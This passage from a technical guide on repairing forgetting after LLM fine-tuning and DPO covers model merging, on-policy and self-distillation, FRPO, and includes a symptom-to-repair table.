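If a weight was 0.40 before the stage and 0.50 after it, α = 0.3 gives 0.43. For a LoRA, the same operation multiplies the trained update by α. The team can produce several merged models in minutes and run the gate's development tests on each.

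The effects of changing α are usually gradual. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) reports merging an ordinary chat model with a reasoning model. As the reasoning model's share rose from 0% to 90%, accuracy increased smoothly and the answers grew longer.

The main dispute is whether merging does more than undo part of the training. Thede and colleagues merged SFT checkpoints with the original models using TIES, which keeps only the largest weight changes (here the top 10%). They concluded that merging can't separate learning from forgetting, because more legal skill came with more forgetting.

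*Thomson* reports a more favourable result. The developers varied the strength of mid-training and then merged each checkpoint with the model from before that stage:

| Setting | Values tested |
|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁶, 1 × 10⁻⁵, 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Training tokens | 20, 40, 100 and 200 billion |
| Ratio of new weights to old | From 1:9 to 10:0 |

Training strength here means the learning rate multiplied by the number of tokens. By this measure, the strongest run was 100 times as strong as the weakest. Every merged model then received the same amount of post-training. Training strongly and then keeping relatively little of the new weights in the merge gave better legal skill and general ability than restrained training.

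Merging can beat gentle training on both the gain in law and the loss elsewhere only if it shrinks the loss faster than the gain. Suppose strong training gains 20 points in law and loses 20 elsewhere, while gentle training gains 4 and loses 4. If a merge at α = 0.3 keeps 8 points of the strong run's gain and only 3 of its loss, it does better than the gentle run on both measures. If gain and loss shrink in proportion, merging has no such advantage.

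The two studies made different comparisons. Thede and colleagues interpolated between one fine-tuned model and its original, and a trade-off between those two points is compatible with the Thomson result. The Thomson sweep also varied how hard the model trained before the merge. Without merging, Thomson's developers saw the same trade-off. LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter runs all reduced learning about as much as they reduced forgetting.

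The timing of the evaluation may matter even more. Thede and colleagues scored their models immediately after merging, whereas Thomson's went through post-training first, which could repair some remaining damage and help the model use its new knowledge. A team that plans to release a merged model without further training should expect a result closer to Thede and colleagues'.

SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights released in July 2025, is a closer precedent for DPO. After preference tuning with a variant of DPO, the model did worse on long inputs. Its developers averaged several preference-tuned checkpoints, then merged 90% of that average with 10% of a mid-training checkpoint that still handled long inputs well. The merge restored the base model's long-context score. The best checkpoint to merge with may therefore be an older one that still has the missing skill. Thomson's developers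 also used merging, and dropped a separate long-context stage after finding that merging, followed by DPO and RL on long tasks, recovered most of what the model had lost.

### A recovery stage

If merging removes too much of the new skill, the team can train the old behaviour back in. Further training on general data is the simplest way, but *Thomson* notes that its cost grows with the severity of the forgetting.

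On-policy distillation uses the earlier checkpoint as a teacher. The damaged model, the student, writes its own answer to a general prompt, and the teacher assigns a probability to every token of that answer. Training then reduces the difference

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 10%, the difference in log probability is 1.8 and training makes the token less likely. If the figures are 20% and 50%, the difference is −0.9 and training makes it more likely. The student always trains on its own current answers. The teacher stays fixed, so the target doesn't drift.

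Thinking Machines used this method to repair the Qwen model trained on company documents, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher and prompts from Tülu 3:

| Checkpoint | Questions about the documents | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, after distillation | 41% | 83% |

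Distillation recovered four of the six points lost in instruction following. IFEval is small enough that the remaining two-point gap could be due to chance. Scores on the documents also rose, although the recovery data included none of them. The model had probably kept some of that knowledge, and better instruction following helped it to express it.

The evidence for this repair is promising but covers only one model and one damaged skill. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) applied the same repair to a 7-billion-weight Qwen model after SFT, with less success. It restored only part of the loss on six benchmarks of general ability. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites GLM-5, a large open model whose developers also used distillation against forgetting, but between RL stages.

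After DPO, the baseline checkpoint can serve as the teacher. The prompts should cover the damaged skills but exclude any prompt whose answer the preference pairs were meant to change, because the model would relearn the old answer from the baseline.

Shenfeld and colleagues propose self-distillation as a way to prevent much of the damage. The same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a question and a worked answer, while the student receives only the question. The student writes a response, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's. The model thus learns from the worked answers without being forced to copy their wording.

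In their tool-use task, the model solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them with the relevant worked answer in its prompt. The teacher had a KL divergence of 0.68 from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT. They also trained Olmo 3 7B Think on medical questions whose answers contained no reasoning:

| Model | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
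| Original | 31.2% | 4,612 |
| After SFT | 23.5% | 3,273 |
| After self-distillation | 43.7% | 4,180 |

SFT taught the model to skip some of its reasoning, while self-distillation largely preserved that reasoning. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On science questions, it did worse than SFT for a 3-billion-weight model, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. Some student models also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", although they had been given no text.

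Related methods can cause severe forgetting. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested SDPO, in which the teacher is the model itself with feedback in its prompt. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. With a frozen teacher, mathematics accuracy reached 56.4% after the first stage but ended at 34.4%, close to the original 32.7%. Tool use ended at 9.9%, down from 48.9%. When the teacher's weights followed the student's more quickly, the model collapsed after the third stage. A model trained with GRPO learned mathematics and science less well at first but finished above the starting model in every category.

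Wang and colleagues argue that training on every token also reinforces the teacher's mistakes and habits. Their result conflicts with an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues in which a model learned three skills in turn through self-distillation without noticeable loss. The methods and tasks differ, so neither result settles the matter. Both methods use a teacher that is given information about the new task, and neither includes examples of older skills in its training loss. Distillation is safer in a recovery stage because the target is the old model's behaviour on old kinds of prompt.

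### Starting again

If every repair restores the old skill only by removing the new one, or if the preference pairs teach something unwanted, the right choice is to return to the baseline and train again with different data or a different method.

Tang rebuilt the preference pairs after the first version failed. The new prompts included the planning instructions, and a filter removed pairs in which the chosen conversation had already gone wrong or the rejected action was correct. The share of candidates discarded ranged from 12% in banking to 57% in retail. In the new version, DPO raised the average reward from 0.338 to 0.355. Other parts of the system had changed too, so the gain can't be credited to the new pairs alone.

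For a DPO stage as short as Thomson's, starting again may take less work than a recovery stage, since most of the work is in building better pairs.

### Making the earlier stage more robust

A team that also controls the earlier stage can prepare the model for later training. FRPO, a robust form of RL from Sabbaghi and colleagues, does this by favouring models whose answers are consistently good.

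Without that consistency, a modest drift can greatly reduce the average reward. Suppose a model's answers earn 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. If a later stage raises the share of bad answers from 10% to 45%, the average reward falls from 0.9 to 0.55, with a KL divergence of only about 0.4.

When the setting λ is large, the objective is roughly the average reward minus a penalty for variation:

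$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{2\lambda}, \qquad \lambda \approx \frac{\mathrm{std}(r)}{\sqrt{2\rho}}$$

Here ρ is the KL divergence that the team expects later training to cause. In the safety experiments, rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.07, and the KL divergence from later training ranged from 0.02 to 0.3 per token. For these values, the formula gives a λ between 0.09 and 0.35, and 0.2 worked best.

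A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 73.0% on MATH500 after training with either GRPO or FRPO. After fine-tuning on code, the GRPO model's score fell to 42.3% and the best FRPO model's fell to 64.5%. Their coding scores were almost identical, so FRPO preserved mathematical ability without blocking new learning.

It still lost 8.5 points, and the later stage used LoRA because updating all the weights had caused a much larger drop. FRPO also needs an RL stage, and these experiments don't show whether a robust version of DPO would work. FRPO reduces later damage, but the next checkpoint still has to pass the gate.

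### From symptom to repair

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match score falls, but the correct option still ranks first | Different answer format or a faulty parser | Read the outputs and score them a second way | Correct the parser, or replay examples in the right format |
| Skill returns with examples in the prompt | Changed default behaviour | Give the baseline the same examples | A little targeted replay or a short recovery stage |
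| Chosen reward is negative while the margin grows | Likelihood displacement | Test skills with few correct answers | An earlier checkpoint, then an SFT term or more distinct pairs |
| Accuracy rises on training pairs and falls on held-out pairs | Overfitting | Compare saved checkpoints | Fewer steps or more pairs |
| Refusals of unsafe requests fall | Pairs of similar refusals, or no refusals in the data | Read the safety pairs | Filter the pairs and replay the baseline's refusals |
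| One skill falls while the DPO logs look healthy | No training data for that skill | Search the pairs and replay data for it | Targeted replay |
| Many skills fall together | Too large a change to the model | Measure KL divergence on held-out prompts | A lower learning rate, or merging |
| Only long inputs fail | Training on short sequences | Plot scores against input length | Merge with a checkpoint that still handles long inputs |
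| Every repair removes the new skill | Conflicting aims or too little capacity | Compare several merge ratios and replay fractions | Start again with new data or a larger model |
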